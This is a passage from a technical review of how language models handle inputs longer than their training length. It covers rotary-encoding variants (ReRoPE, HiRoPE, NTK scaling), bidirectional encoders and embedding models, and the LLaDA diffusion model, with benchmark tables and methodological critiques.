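At 24,000 tokens, about 1.5 times the training length, each model almost always failed at one of the three positions, although perplexity was still improving at that length. Distance alone can't explain this, because the 13B model always found the function at the start, 24,000 tokens back, but hardly ever found the one 14,400 tokens back, which is within the training length.

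Rozière and colleagues tested code completion on LCC, where the model writes the next line of a long Python, Java or C# file. They resampled it to include more long files, bringing the average prompt to about 17,000 tokens. The models fine-tuned on long contexts read the whole prompt, while the versions from before that fine-tuning read only the last 4,000 tokens. The fine-tuned models got 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points more lines exactly right, so the extra text helped, but the earlier versions still reached 92% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' scores. About half the prompts were within the 16,384-token training length, so the gain is not clear evidence of extrapolation.

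### Giving distant code familiar positions

Code Llama needed billions of tokens of long-context training. Two other methods, ReRoPE and HiRoPE, change only how the model counts positions.

Jianlin Su, who had led the work on rotary encoding, described ReRoPE in *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings* (2023). It caps the distance between two tokens at a window w, so that the rotation depends on

min(i − j, w)

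Tokens less than w apart keep their exact distances, and all others count as w apart. If w is below the training length, no distance is new to the model. With w set to 1,024, Llama 2's loss fell from 1.50 at 4K tokens to 1.43 at 8K and 1.40 at 16K. Su notes that the method takes more computation. It also removes information about the order of distant tokens. If a program assigns a variable twice, and both assignments are more than w tokens back, the rotation no longer shows which came later. A "leaky" version avoids this by letting distances beyond w keep growing, but more slowly.

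Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HiRoPE*, use the structure of the program instead. HiRoPE, short for "hierarchical rotary position embedding", gives each token two numbers: one for its function or class, and one for its position within it. Suppose that a model has a training length of 100 tokens and has to read this file:

| Function | Length in tokens | Ordinary position of its last token | HiRoPE numbers of its last token |
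|---|---|---|---|
| `load_samples` | 80 | 79 | Function 0, token 79 |
| `mean_latency` | 60 | 139 | Function 1, token 59 |
| `write_report` | 90 | 229 | Function 2, token 89 |

Ordinary positions exceed the trained range of 0 to 99 early in the second function, but both HiRoPE numbers stay within it. In principle, the model could read 100 functions of 100 tokens each, for a total of 10,000 tokens, the square of its training length.

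The faster half of the rotary pairs uses the token number, and the slower half uses the function number. In Llama 2, the pairs that reach unfamiliar angles on longer inputs (pairs 46 to 63) are all in the slower half, and the function numbers used there are small. Tokens less than 512 apart keep their ordinary distances. For tokens further apart, the method adds 511 to the difference between their function numbers, presumably so they do not appear closer than nearby tokens.

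Zhang and colleagues tested HiRoPE on four general-purpose models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 and Sheared-LLaMA had training lengths of 4,096 tokens, and TinyLlama and Vicuna had training lengths of 2,048. On code files of 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, HiRoPE had the lowest perplexity with every model. It lowered TinyLlama's perplexity from 2,963 to 2.23, but its lead over similar methods was small. With Llama 2, it scored 1.98, compared with 2.05 for ReRoPE and 2.01 for Self-Extend, which makes groups of distant tokens share a position.

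Most of HiRoPE's benefit probably comes from keeping the position numbers small, and the structure of the code may not matter much. HiRoPE also did slightly better than the other methods on ordinary prose, where Zhang and colleagues replaced functions with arbitrary blocks of 128 tokens. On code, however, dividing by function worked better than dividing into statements or fixed blocks.

They also designed a harder task, in which the model must list the name of every function and class that a file defines. They used 56 files from projects such as NumPy and TensorFlow, averaging about 13,000 tokens and 13 names each. The table shows the share of names each model found.

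| Model | Unmodified | ReRoPE | HiRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 0.7% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.7% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.7% | 6.4% | 7.2% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as "almost a hundredfold improvement on average", but the scores rose by factors of 11 to 76, and even the best model found fewer than two names per file. GPT-3.5, with a 16K window, found 72% of the names. Without scores on short files, it is unclear how much of the failure was due to length and how much to the task.

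The results for code completion look much better. With HiRoPE, Llama 2's edit similarity on LCC was 66.6% in the shortest group of files and 65.4% in the longest. With ReRoPE, it was 65.8% and 63.2%, while the unmodified model fell from 54.5% to 4.1%. ReRoPE did better than HiRoPE in 6 of the 24 comparisons, including all three with TinyLlama on LCC, although Zhang and colleagues write that HiRoPE "consistently outperforms" the alternatives.

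Both methods prevent the collapse, but these scores don't show whether the models use distant code, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a model that read only the end of each file. In the Code Llama experiment, such a model did nearly as well as one that read everything.

### A comparison mostly within the training length

Ghosh and Gupta (2026), in *An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code via Positional Embeddings*, compared ways to handle long code without further training. They used the same four models as Zhang and colleagues and tested them on LCC. They compared ordinary rotary encoding, ReRoPE and three attention methods. One of the three, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and drops those in between. The other two, paged attention and flash attention, save memory and time. The table gives the edit similarity on Python files.

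| Method | Llama 2 | Sheared-LLaMA | Vicuna | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotary | 12.2% | 17.3% | 23.9% | 8.9% |
| ReRoPE | 22.8% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 19.3% |
| StreamingLLM | 18.5% | 17.6% | 18.9% | 12.7% |
| Paged attention | 19.9% | 15.1% | 22.8% | 2.3% |
| Flash attention | 12.2% | 17.3% | 23.9% | 11.0% |

Ghosh and Gupta conclude that ReRoPE is best at preserving the structure of long code, while paged attention is best at producing exact matches. ReRoPE had the highest edit similarity in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, but exact match was below 1% everywhere, and the experiment provides little evidence about extrapolation.

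Most of the inputs were too short to test extrapolation well. They averaged about 3,100 tokens, and three quarters were shorter than about 3,800, so most fitted within the 4,096-token training length of Llama 2 and Sheared-LLaMA. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, but Rozière and colleagues also found that over half of the original LCC test files had fewer than 4,096 Llama tokens. Most inputs exceeded the training length of Vicuna and TinyLlama, but they were usually less than twice as long. Ghosh and Gupta acknowledge that they lacked the computing resources to test very long inputs.

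Two of the methods, flash attention and paged attention, also cannot affect extrapolation because, apart from rounding, neither changes what the model computes. Flash attention calculates the standard attention formula block by block, so less data moves between fast and slow memory. Paged attention stores keys and values in scattered blocks of memory, which wastes less space. Ghosh and Gupta attribute the low edit similarity of paged attention partly to its using only part of the context at a time, but their formula for paged attention sums over every block.

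These two methods are still a useful check on the experiment, because they should score the same as ordinary rotary encoding. Flash attention does so for Llama 2. But on C# files, Vicuna scored 15.4% with ordinary rotary encoding, 25.0% with flash attention and 25.2% with paged attention. Something else in the set-up, such as the software that ran the models, must have caused this gap of almost 10 points, which is nearly as large as ReRoPE's lead of 10.6 points with Llama 2 on Python.

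All the scores are also surprisingly low. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same 512-token ReRoPE window and measured an edit similarity of 63% to 67% on LCC, about three times as high as these scores. The scores may be low because Ghosh and Gupta had the models generate 100 tokens, although the correct answer is a single line. If they did not cut the output at the end of the line, a model could write `return total / count if count else 0` correctly, continue for 300 more characters, and score less than 20%.

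The small window may have hurt ReRoPE too. According to UCM's *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings*, a guide for a model-serving tool, users generally set the window to the model's pre-training length. With a window of 4,096 tokens, Llama 2's pre-training length, ReRoPE would have left most of these inputs unchanged.

### What does training add?

Rozière and colleagues tested the larger base and the long-context training separately on an early version of the 7B model. The table shows how often each version retrieved a function placed 20% of the way into the prompt. All long-context training used sequences of 16,384 tokens.

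| Version | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base, no long-context training | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Larger base, no long-context training | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original base, long-context training | 93.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position interpolation, long-context training | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Larger base, long-context training | 95.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 85.9% |

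Neither change worked without the other. In this table, the two combinations that worked differ clearly only at 24,000 tokens. Position interpolation by a factor of four keeps the angles familiar only up to 16,384 tokens, whereas the larger base leaves room for longer inputs. But even within the training length, when the function was at the very start of a 16,000-token prompt, the model found it only 2.3% of the time with position interpolation, compared with 54.7% with the larger base.

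Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, found that the training does not need long sequences. They used OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a window of 4,096 tokens, and raised its RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000. They tested the model on completing lines that use code from elsewhere in the same project. Each prompt contained other files from the repository, and the model read either its last 4K or its last 16K tokens. They scored completions by exact match.

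| Version | 4K of context | 16K of context |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Larger base only | 16.6% | 9.8% |
| Training on single files of up to 4K, original base | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| Training on single files of up to 4K, larger base | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Training on 16K of repository code, larger base | 37.0% | 48.8% |

The fourth row is the best evidence in this section that a code model can use inputs longer than its training sequences. The model never trained on sequences longer than 4,096 tokens, yet it scored 9 points higher with 16K tokens of context than with 4K. This is context extension, since Sapronov and Glukhov changed the encoding, but the training took only 72 million tokens, compared with about 6 billion for the long-context stage of the 7B Code Llama.

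Longer training sequences added another 3.6 points, but only because they contained relevant code. When Sapronov and Glukhov filled the extra space with random tokens, the model scored 44.5%, slightly less than after training on single files.

Both experiments probably understate how much changing the encoding can help without training. For a fourfold extension, NTK-aware scaling would set the base to about 41,000, and a jump to 500,000 or 1,000,000 disturbs the model much more. ReRoPE and HiRoPE kept completion scores high without training, but they did little for the harder task of listing names.

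*OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the content of the training text. Most code depends on functions from other repositories, which a model doesn't see if its training sequences come from one repository at a time. The OctoLong program starts from a Python file, finds the functions and classes the file uses, and retrieves their definitions from installed packages. It repeats this for the retrieved code, for up to ten steps or 128K tokens. By a measure based on LongPPL, about 7% of the tokens in the resulting texts depend on distant context, compared with 1.8% in code from single repositories.

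Paul and colleagues mixed 6.2 billion tokens of this code into a training set of about 50 billion and used it to extend Qwen3 models from 32K to 128K tokens, raising the rotary base from 1 million to 10 million. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.9% on RepoQA at 64K tokens and 61.7% at 128K. An otherwise similar model, trained on a mixture without the cross-repository code, scored 64.2% and 58.9%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that code, because the other mixture had different proportions of everything else, including three times the share of books. They tested nothing longer than 128K, so their results show how well the models use their training length rather than how far they extrapolate beyond it.

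The gain of about 3 points on RepoQA is similar to the 3.6 points that Sapronov and Glukhov gained by training on repository code, so better training text seems to bring a modest improvement once a model can handle the length. Making OpenCoder able to handle 16K had a much larger effect, raising its score at that length from zero to 45.2%. This required both a new base and some training with it.

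## Do bidirectional encoders extrapolate?

On the available evidence, bidirectional encoders extrapolate when their positional encoding allows it, and attending in both directions gives no clear advantage. These encoders turn a text into vectors and let every token attend to every other. BERT consists only of an encoder, while T5 adds a causal decoder that writes the answer. Text-embedding models reduce a whole text to one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. None of these models generates text by diffusion, so they help separate the effect of bidirectional attention from that of diffusion.

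### What changes without a causal mask

An encoder lacks the information about order that a causal mask provides. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that causal models without positional encodings performed nearly as well as ordinary ones, but masked language models like BERT did not. The information comes from the mask rather than from training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that when an untrained causal model received random vectors as input, its vectors still carried information about position, and more of it with each layer.

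Relative encodings also have to handle distances in two directions. Günther, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Jina Embeddings 2*, use a symmetric version of ALiBi:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ − m|i − j|

When an encoder's attention bias depends only on distance, a token five places back gets the same penalty as one five places ahead. Reversing `total / count` to `count / total` keeps the distances between tokens the same, so with this bias alone each token would get the same vector in both. BERT-style encoders add a special token at the start of the input, which gives the model a way to distinguish the two orders.

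T5's encoder learns separate biases for the two directions. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) reports that it uses 16 of its 32 buckets for each direction. Each distance up to 7 tokens has its own bucket, and the last bucket covers all distances of 91 tokens or more. Rotary encoding needs no adjustment for direction, because a negative distance reverses the rotation.

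Longer inputs also affect more tokens in a bidirectional encoder than in a causal model. If a causal model trained on 512-token inputs reads 1,024 tokens, the first 512 get the same vectors they would get if the text stopped there. In an encoder, every token attends to all 1,024, so every vector is computed over more tokens than in training. Bidirectional attention therefore seems slightly more prone to dilution.

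### Embedding models trained at 512 tokens

Günther and colleagues trained their encoders on the first 512 tokens of each web document, masking 30% of the tokens. They then measured how often the models restored masked words in inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy did not drop. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems, because nearby words are often enough to restore a missing one, just as they are often enough to achieve low perplexity. The test documents also came from the same collection as the training documents, which averaged only about 470 tokens. Unless Günther and colleagues selected long documents, most inputs in the 8,192-token test were far shorter than 8,192 tokens.

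The models were then fine-tuned to produce embeddings, again on texts of up to 512 tokens, and tested on different lengths of each document. Reading 8,192 tokens instead of 512 made them much better at finding the book or film script that a question was about. It also made them better at grouping patents by category, but slightly worse at grouping articles about cities by country, probably because the first paragraph usually names the country.

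The model benefited from text beyond its training length, but this does not show that it connected distant tokens. Its embedding is the average of all the token vectors. Including more of a book changes that average even if no token attends beyond its own paragraph.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongEmbed*, tested embedding models on two synthetic tasks and four realistic ones. In the passkey task, the model has to pick the document that contains a named person's passkey from 100 candidates. The needle task is similar, but the target is a fact hidden in a long essay. Both use eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 tokens, with the target at a random position.

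A model that reads only the first 512 tokens can find every passkey at the two shortest lengths, half of them at 1,024 tokens, a quarter at 2,048 and so on, for an average of 37%. The table compares expected scores like these with the actual ones. All the models were trained only on texts of up to 512 tokens. E5 uses learned absolute positions, and E5-RoPE is a version that Zhu and colleagues trained in the same way but with rotary encoding.

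| Model | Tokens read | Expected passkey score | Actual passkey score | Needle score | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 512 | 37% | 38.0% | 28.5% | 41.0 |
| E5-RoPE | 512 | 37% | 38.5% | 31.5% | 40.5 |
| Jina v2 (symmetric ALiBi) | 8,192 | 84% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 58.2 |
| E5, new position vectors trained | 4,096 | 73% | 67.3% | 41.5% | 56.6 |
| E5-RoPE, averaged chunks | 4,096 | 73% | 42.5% | 50.8% | 52.9 |
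| E5-RoPE, Self-Extend | 4,096 | 73% | 73.5% | 53.5% | 60.8 |

Jina's passkey score is about what we would expect from a model that read only the first 1,024 tokens but used them perfectly. Jina may also have missed some passkeys in short documents, so 1,024 tokens is only a rough estimate of its range. Its average over the six tasks was still close to the 58.9 of BGE-M3, a larger model trained for 8K inputs.

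The row for averaged chunks supports the objection about pooling. Zhu and colleagues split each document into 512-token pieces, embedded each one separately and averaged the results. No token could attend to anything outside its piece, yet the average score rose by 12.4 points, about 60% of the gain from Self-Extend. Position interpolation scored 51.9, no better than chunking. Without this control, an embedding model's improvement on longer documents is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation. The passkey task is more revealing, because Self-Extend scored 31 points higher on it than averaged chunks did.

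E5 and E5-RoPE performed almost equally at 512 tokens, but E5-RoPE was easier to extend. Zhu and colleagues had to train new position vectors for E5, while E5-RoPE did better when extended without further training. Training only the new vectors does leave E5's behaviour on short inputs unchanged. They conclude that rotary models "can better extrapolate", but in this report's terms they compared context extension. They truncated documents for the unmodified models, so neither model processed more than 512 tokens without being extended.

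### Training at the longer length instead

In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) first trained ModernBERT on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024. They then raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 160,000 in the third of the layers that attend to the whole input (the rest attend only within a 128-token window), and trained on another 300 billion tokens at a length of 8,192. ModernBERT's results at 8,192 therefore show how well it uses its training length, not whether it extrapolates. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) describes similar encoders trained at 16K tokens with a base of 1,000,000, which the developers chose because in theory it extrapolates further.

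ModernBERT's results also show how much information pooling can lose. Warner and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version for search on short passages only, then tested it on long documents. With one vector per document, it scored 27.4 out of 100, barely better than the original BERT's 23.9. With a vector for every token and each query word matched to the closest one, ModernBERT scored 80.2 and BERT 28.1. ModernBERT's token vectors evidently contained the necessary information, but much of it was lost in the single vector. Fine-tuning on long documents raised ModernBERT's single-vector score to 44.0.

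Embeddings can get worse with length well before a model reaches its training length. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether embeddings reflect a change to one sentence of a text. Scores fell by 16.0% from single sentences to paragraphs, which normally fit within 512 tokens. Varied content is part of the reason. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that embeddings crowded together more for texts made of different sentences than for texts that repeated one sentence.

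### T5's encoder at 30 times its training length

T5 avoids the pooling problem because its decoder can attend to every vector from the encoder. Chi and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions, on three retrieval tasks with inputs of up to about 15,000 tokens. They took its training length to be 512 tokens. The unmodified 11-billion-parameter model averaged 97%, the strongest result for direct extrapolation by an encoder in this section. The smaller Flan-T5-XL averaged 87%. It always found a passkey, but its accuracy at looking up one line in a list fell from 96% with 200 lines to 26% with 680.

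The main problem was that attention became diluted over longer inputs. In Flan-T5-XL, the entropy of the attention weights on the line task rose from 3.47 at 512 tokens to 7.04 at 15,000, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,140 tokens instead of 32. Chi and colleagues sharpened attention with a temperature, as YaRN does, and chose the temperature that kept the largest attention weight, on average, the same as at 512 tokens. This raised the score with 680 lines from 26% to 62% without changing the model's weights or positional encoding. Matching the entropy instead sharpened attention too much for the smallest model, and its average score fell from 76% to 48%.

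Sharpening also helped when each question came with 30 documents, or about 5,000 tokens. Flan-T5-XL gained 6.0 points when the answer was in the tenth document but only 0.9 when it was in the last. Chi and colleagues suggest that text in the middle competes with text on both sides.

The results on code were less impressive. Chi and colleagues gave CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters and a training length of 768 tokens, the same kind of retrieval test as Code Llama, with about 16,000 tokens of code. It scored 0% unmodified and 87% with sharpened attention. T5's bias gave the model familiar position signals at that length, but these alone were not enough for retrieval. They also tested next-line completion on LCC. The table gives exact-match scores by input length.

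| Version | 1K–2K tokens | 2K–3K | 4K–5K | 6K–7K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.6% | 19.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Sharpened attention | 21.1% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Unmodified, last 768 tokens only | 20.0% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% |

The last row is the control that the HiRoPE experiments lacked. Sharpening prevented the collapse, but reading the whole input rather than its last 768 tokens added at most 3.3 points. In the longest group, the truncated version scored 2 points higher on edit similarity. The retrieval test shows that the encoder could use distant code, but completing a line seldom required it.

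### Is it the direction or the encoding?

A controlled test would be to train two language models that differ only in whether they use a causal mask, then evaluate both on inputs longer than their training length. No published study appears to have done this with full-size models.

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to come close to answering this question. It compares encoder–decoder models with purely causal ones, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, all trained with rotary encoding on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The causal models' perplexity stayed fairly stable up to 4,096 tokens, then rose steeply, especially in the larger models. The encoder–decoder models deteriorated more smoothly, although they were often worse on inputs below 4,096 tokens.

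Bidirectional attention is unlikely to explain the difference between the encoder–decoder and causal models. The encoder never read past its training length of 1,024 tokens. It read the first 1, 512 or 1,024 tokens of each text, and the causal decoder read the rest. Changing how much the encoder read also made little difference to how perplexity rose on long inputs. The encoder–decoder models also had an extra normalisation step and learned to predict only half as many tokens as the causal models. Zhang and colleagues found that attention to the nearest tokens faded faster in the causal models as the text went on, but they call the underlying reason unclear.

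In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks with inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on up to 256, using nine positional encodings and three model sizes. Success on longer inputs depended strongly on the encoding, and no single encoding worked for every task. Sinusoidal encoding worked for looking up an item by its index, and relative encodings worked for finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol. Only NoPE, which needs a causal mask to convey order, could match brackets nested to any depth.

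Individual encodings also behaved similarly with and without the mask, although the models and tests differ:

- With ALiBi and a training length of 512, a causal model that Press and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 9.79 at 512 tokens and 9.54 at 2,048. Jina's bidirectional encoders were similarly stable with ALiBi.
- T5's bias supported retrieval far beyond the training length in Flan-T5's encoder, and also in the causal HiLS model that Hu and colleagues trained, which failed at twice its training length when it used rotary encoding.
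- Rotary encoding could be stretched in both cases. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an embedding model built on a causal one, which found every passkey within 4K tokens but deteriorated quickly beyond that. With a rotary base of 100,000, it stayed above 90% up to 32K, at a small cost on shorter inputs.

The position encoding and the sharpness of attention are enough to explain these results, without bidirectional attention. However, none of the encoder experiments above tested an unmodified rotary encoder on complete inputs longer than its training length. Bidirectional attention may therefore still make the failure of rotary encoding in particular less severe.

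## How do diffusion language models behave past their training length?

Unlike the encoders in the earlier experiments, diffusion language models have been tested as unmodified rotary models with bidirectional attention on complete inputs longer than their training length. *LongLLaDA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from the first section, and Llama 3, an autoregressive model of the same size, on such inputs. LLaDA's training length is 4,096 tokens and Llama 3's is 8,192. Both use a rotary base of 500,000.

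In a needle test, each model found every needle within its training length. Past 8K tokens, Llama 3 found none, not even those close to the question. LLaDA still found needles in inputs of up to 24K tokens, but only in about the last 4K. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "local perception" and compare it to a sliding window.

The average scores on RULER, for the base versions of both models without any changes, show the same contrast:

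| Model | Training length | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 4K | 89.1% | 49.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 | 8K | 94.4% | 92.5% | 0.0% |

At twice its training length, LLaDA keeps 56% of its 4K score, while Llama 3 keeps none. This difference is real, but a fixed window of the last 4K tokens accounts for nearly all of what LLaDA retains, so deleting the earlier tokens would give about the same result. A model that could use only that window would find half of the needles at 8K and a quarter at 16K, and LLaDA scored 53.8% and 22.0% on RULER's needle tasks at those lengths.

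Truncating the input would also help Llama 3. Given only the last 8K tokens of a 16K input, it should find about half of the needles, more than LLaDA finds at that length. Local perception is therefore a milder failure, and useful if nobody checks the input's length, but it does not let the model use more text.

Later measurements agree well at 8K and less well at 16K. *UltraLLaDA* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.7% at 8K for the same base model and complete failure at 16K. For LLaDA-1.5, a version further trained on human preferences, Liu and colleagues measured 51.0% at 8K and 22.1% at 16K. *Efficient Long-Context Modeling in Diffusion Language Models via Block Approximate Sparse Attention* (2026) reports 50.3% at 8K, 15.7% at 16K and failure at 32K for LLaDA-1.5. It also reports a needle score of only 8.6% at 16K, so the usable window may shrink as the input grows.

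Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, also showed local perception, but its usable range was only about 2K tokens. That matches the 2,048-token sequences used in its diffusion training. Dream was initialized from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model with a 32K window, so it lost most of that range in the conversion to diffusion.

Retrieval also depends on the number of sampling steps. LLaDA had to write 32 tokens, normally in 32 steps. When Liu and colleagues allowed it only one or four steps, the base model retrieved nothing from inputs longer than 8K. With 8 or 16 steps, it found needles in the last 25% of a 16K input and almost the last 10% of a 24K input. These shares are about 4,100 and 2,400 tokens, so the extra steps restored retrieval near the end of the input but did not extend its range past the training length.

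### How stable is the perplexity?

Liu and colleagues also found that LLaDA's perplexity stayed "remarkably stable" on longer inputs, while Llama 3's rose sharply on inputs beyond 8K tokens. The version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 keeps this claim (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

A diffusion model's perplexity is not directly comparable with an autoregressive model's, so these results show only how each model's perplexity changes with length. Researchers estimate LLaDA's perplexity by masking tokens at random, measuring how well it restores them, and averaging over several sets of masks. Many masked tokens have visible neighbours on both sides, so LLaDA can restore them without using distant text.

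He et al. measured LLaDA's perplexity on a 128K-token text from a collection of books. Perplexity rose from about 12 at 4K tokens to 16.8 at 32K, then reached about 344 at 128K. This supports the claim that the model is stable up to roughly eight times its training length, but not beyond.

In a smaller experiment, *Mask-Pattern Position Augmentation* (Sarkar and Daimi, 2026) reported a much larger rise in perplexity for the instruction-tuned LLaDA, from 2.58 at 4,096 tokens to 19.51 at 8,192. Sarkar and Daimi tested only one government report with four sets of random masks, and they describe their results as preliminary. Their result is a reason to be cautious about the word "stable", but the milder rise is more credible because two other groups found something similar.

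Perplexity and retrieval did not improve together in these experiments. He et al. found that stretching LLaDA's rotary encoding raised its RULER score at 16K from complete failure to 45.5% but made its perplexity at that length slightly worse. Sarkar and Daimi's method compresses the positions, as position interpolation does, and adds an offset that depends on the share of masked tokens so far. It lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 19.51 to 3.12, but needle accuracy was 60% with or without it.

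The masks probably contributed little to that drop in perplexity, though Sarkar and Daimi did not test position interpolation alone. In their needle test, an 8K input contained at most 64 masks, and with their settings the offset was less than a third of one position.

Their retrieval results for unmodified LLaDA also fit local perception less well than the paper suggests. At 8K, the model missed needles placed 25% and 50% of the way into the text but found one at the start, about 8,000 tokens back. It also found a simpler target, a five-digit passkey, at all five depths. This is weak evidence, with only one trial per depth, but it suggests that the model can sometimes retrieve information from outside the window.

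### Does attention in both directions explain the difference?

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's milder failure to its bidirectional training. In a causal model trained at 8,192 tokens, a query attends to keys 0 to 8,191 tokens behind it. In LLaDA, a query also attends to keys ahead of it, so the relative positions in training run from −4,095 to 4,095. They argue that this range covers more of the possible rotation angles, so the model encounters fewer angles on longer inputs that it did not see in training.

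The argument works for some rotary pairs. Pair 33, for example, takes 5,453 tokens to complete a turn. Within 4,096 tokens it turns by at most 270° in either direction, but the two directions together cover the whole circle. At a distance of 5,000 tokens it has turned by 330°, which is the same angle as −30°. That angle occurred in LLaDA's training whenever a key was 453 tokens on the other side of the query.

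However, very few pairs benefit from counting both directions. Pairs 0 to 31 already complete a turn within 4,096 tokens in one direction. Adding the other direction completes the circle for pairs 32, 33 and 34, and very nearly for pair 35. The other 28 pairs still reach new angles on longer inputs, and the slowest of them turns only 0.6° in each direction during training.

Another difficulty is that Llama 3 has the same base as LLaDA and twice the training length. Its distances of 0 to 8,191 therefore cover an arc as wide as LLaDA's −4,095 to 4,095, and both models complete the circle in the same pairs. The amount of the circle covered in training cannot by itself explain why one model collapses and the other does not. Liu and colleagues stress that Llama 3 never learns negative relative positions, but these never occur in a causal model, even on longer inputs.

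The paper concedes that negative relative positions do not increase the maximum distance the model sees in training. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−x) = cos(x), and a perfect match between a query and a key gets the same score whether the key is 3,000 tokens ahead or 3,000 tokens behind. The paper uses this to explain why LLaDA cannot retrieve information from further away than its training length. That explanation is plausible, but the claim that bidirectional training keeps the model stable needs separate support.

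Liu and colleagues used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, to plot the queries and keys in each model's final layer as it processed a government report. Llama 3's vectors formed different clusters within and beyond 8K tokens, while LLaDA's showed no such shift at 4K. The plots illustrate that LLaDA stays more stable, but the models differ in training data, training task and training length as well as in the direction of attention, and any of these might be responsible. Liu and colleagues did not train a pair of models that differed only in the direction of attention.

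Liu and colleagues point out that autoregressive models with a small rotary base, like diffusion models, keep a fairly flat perplexity curve while using only local text. This local perception can therefore occur with causal attention, given a suitable position encoding.

### Stretching LLaDA's encoding

LongLLaDA is also the name of a method, which applies NTK-aware scaling to LLaDA without further training. It multiplies the rotary base by a factor λ, using the scaling rule for autoregressive models from an earlier section:

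λ = (1 / base) · (t / 2π)^(d / critical dimension)

Here t is the target length and d is 128. LLaDA's critical dimension is 2 · ⌈64 · log₅₀₀₀₀₀(4,096 / 2π)⌉ = 2 · ⌈31.6⌉ = 64, so the exponent is 2. Liu and colleagues rounded each result up:

| Target length | t / 2π | Calculated λ | λ used | Result in the needle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1,304 | 3.4 | 4 | Nearly perfect at every depth |
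| 16K | 2,608 | 13.6 | 14 | Nearly perfect at every depth |
| 24K | 3,911 | 30.6 | 31 | Weaker in the middle of the input |
| 32K | 5,215 | 54.4 | 55 | No further extension |

(The formula in the main text of the paper has 10⁻⁴ in place of 1/base, which would give 170 for the first row. The version in the appendix produces the factors that they used.)

Past the new limit, LLaDA again showed local perception, but with a larger window. With λ = 4, it scored 51.8% on RULER's needle tasks at 16K, about what one would expect if it used only the last 8K tokens.

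Scaling also removes most of the difference between LLaDA and Llama 3. The next table compares their RULER averages at twice their training lengths, with ranges covering the scaling factors in the paper.

| Model | Input length | Unmodified | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 8K | 49.8% | 84.7–87.1% |
| Llama 3, base | 16K | 0.0% | 87.2–88.1% |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 8K | 49.8% | 85.8–91.3% |
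| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 16K | 0.0% | 86.4–88.8% |

Changing one constant in the position encoding raised the base version of Llama 3 from zero to 88.1% at 16K tokens. Its collapse therefore came largely from unfamiliar rotation angles, not from an inability of causal attention to handle that length. The best scaled LLaDA base model reached 78.0% at the same length, ten points lower, although this was four times its training length. On these results, a developer who intends to adjust the encoding anyway has little reason to prefer LLaDA.

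When He and colleagues ran LongLLaDA themselves, they got much lower scores of 65.2% at 8K and 45.5% at 16K. They describe their baseline as extended to 32K, so they may have used the largest factor at every length. That would fit the finding that λ = 55 no longer worked well.

### Counting words and answering questions

The models also differed on RULER in ways that have little to do with extrapolation. At 4K, within both models' training lengths, LLaDA's base model scored 65.2% on aggregation and Llama 3 scored 98.1%. On question answering, LLaDA led 82.5% to 67.5%.

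Liu and colleagues include variable tracking in aggregation, but LLaDA is not weak at it. When He and colleagues scored it separately, LLaDA tracked variables perfectly at 4K. It scored only 45.8% on finding the most frequent words, which requires keeping count across the whole input.

Scaling the rotary encoding raised LLaDA's aggregation score at 4K from 65.2% to 82.3%, even though inputs of that length needed no extension. This gain, which the scaling rule does not predict, shows that changing the rotary base can affect a task for reasons other than length.

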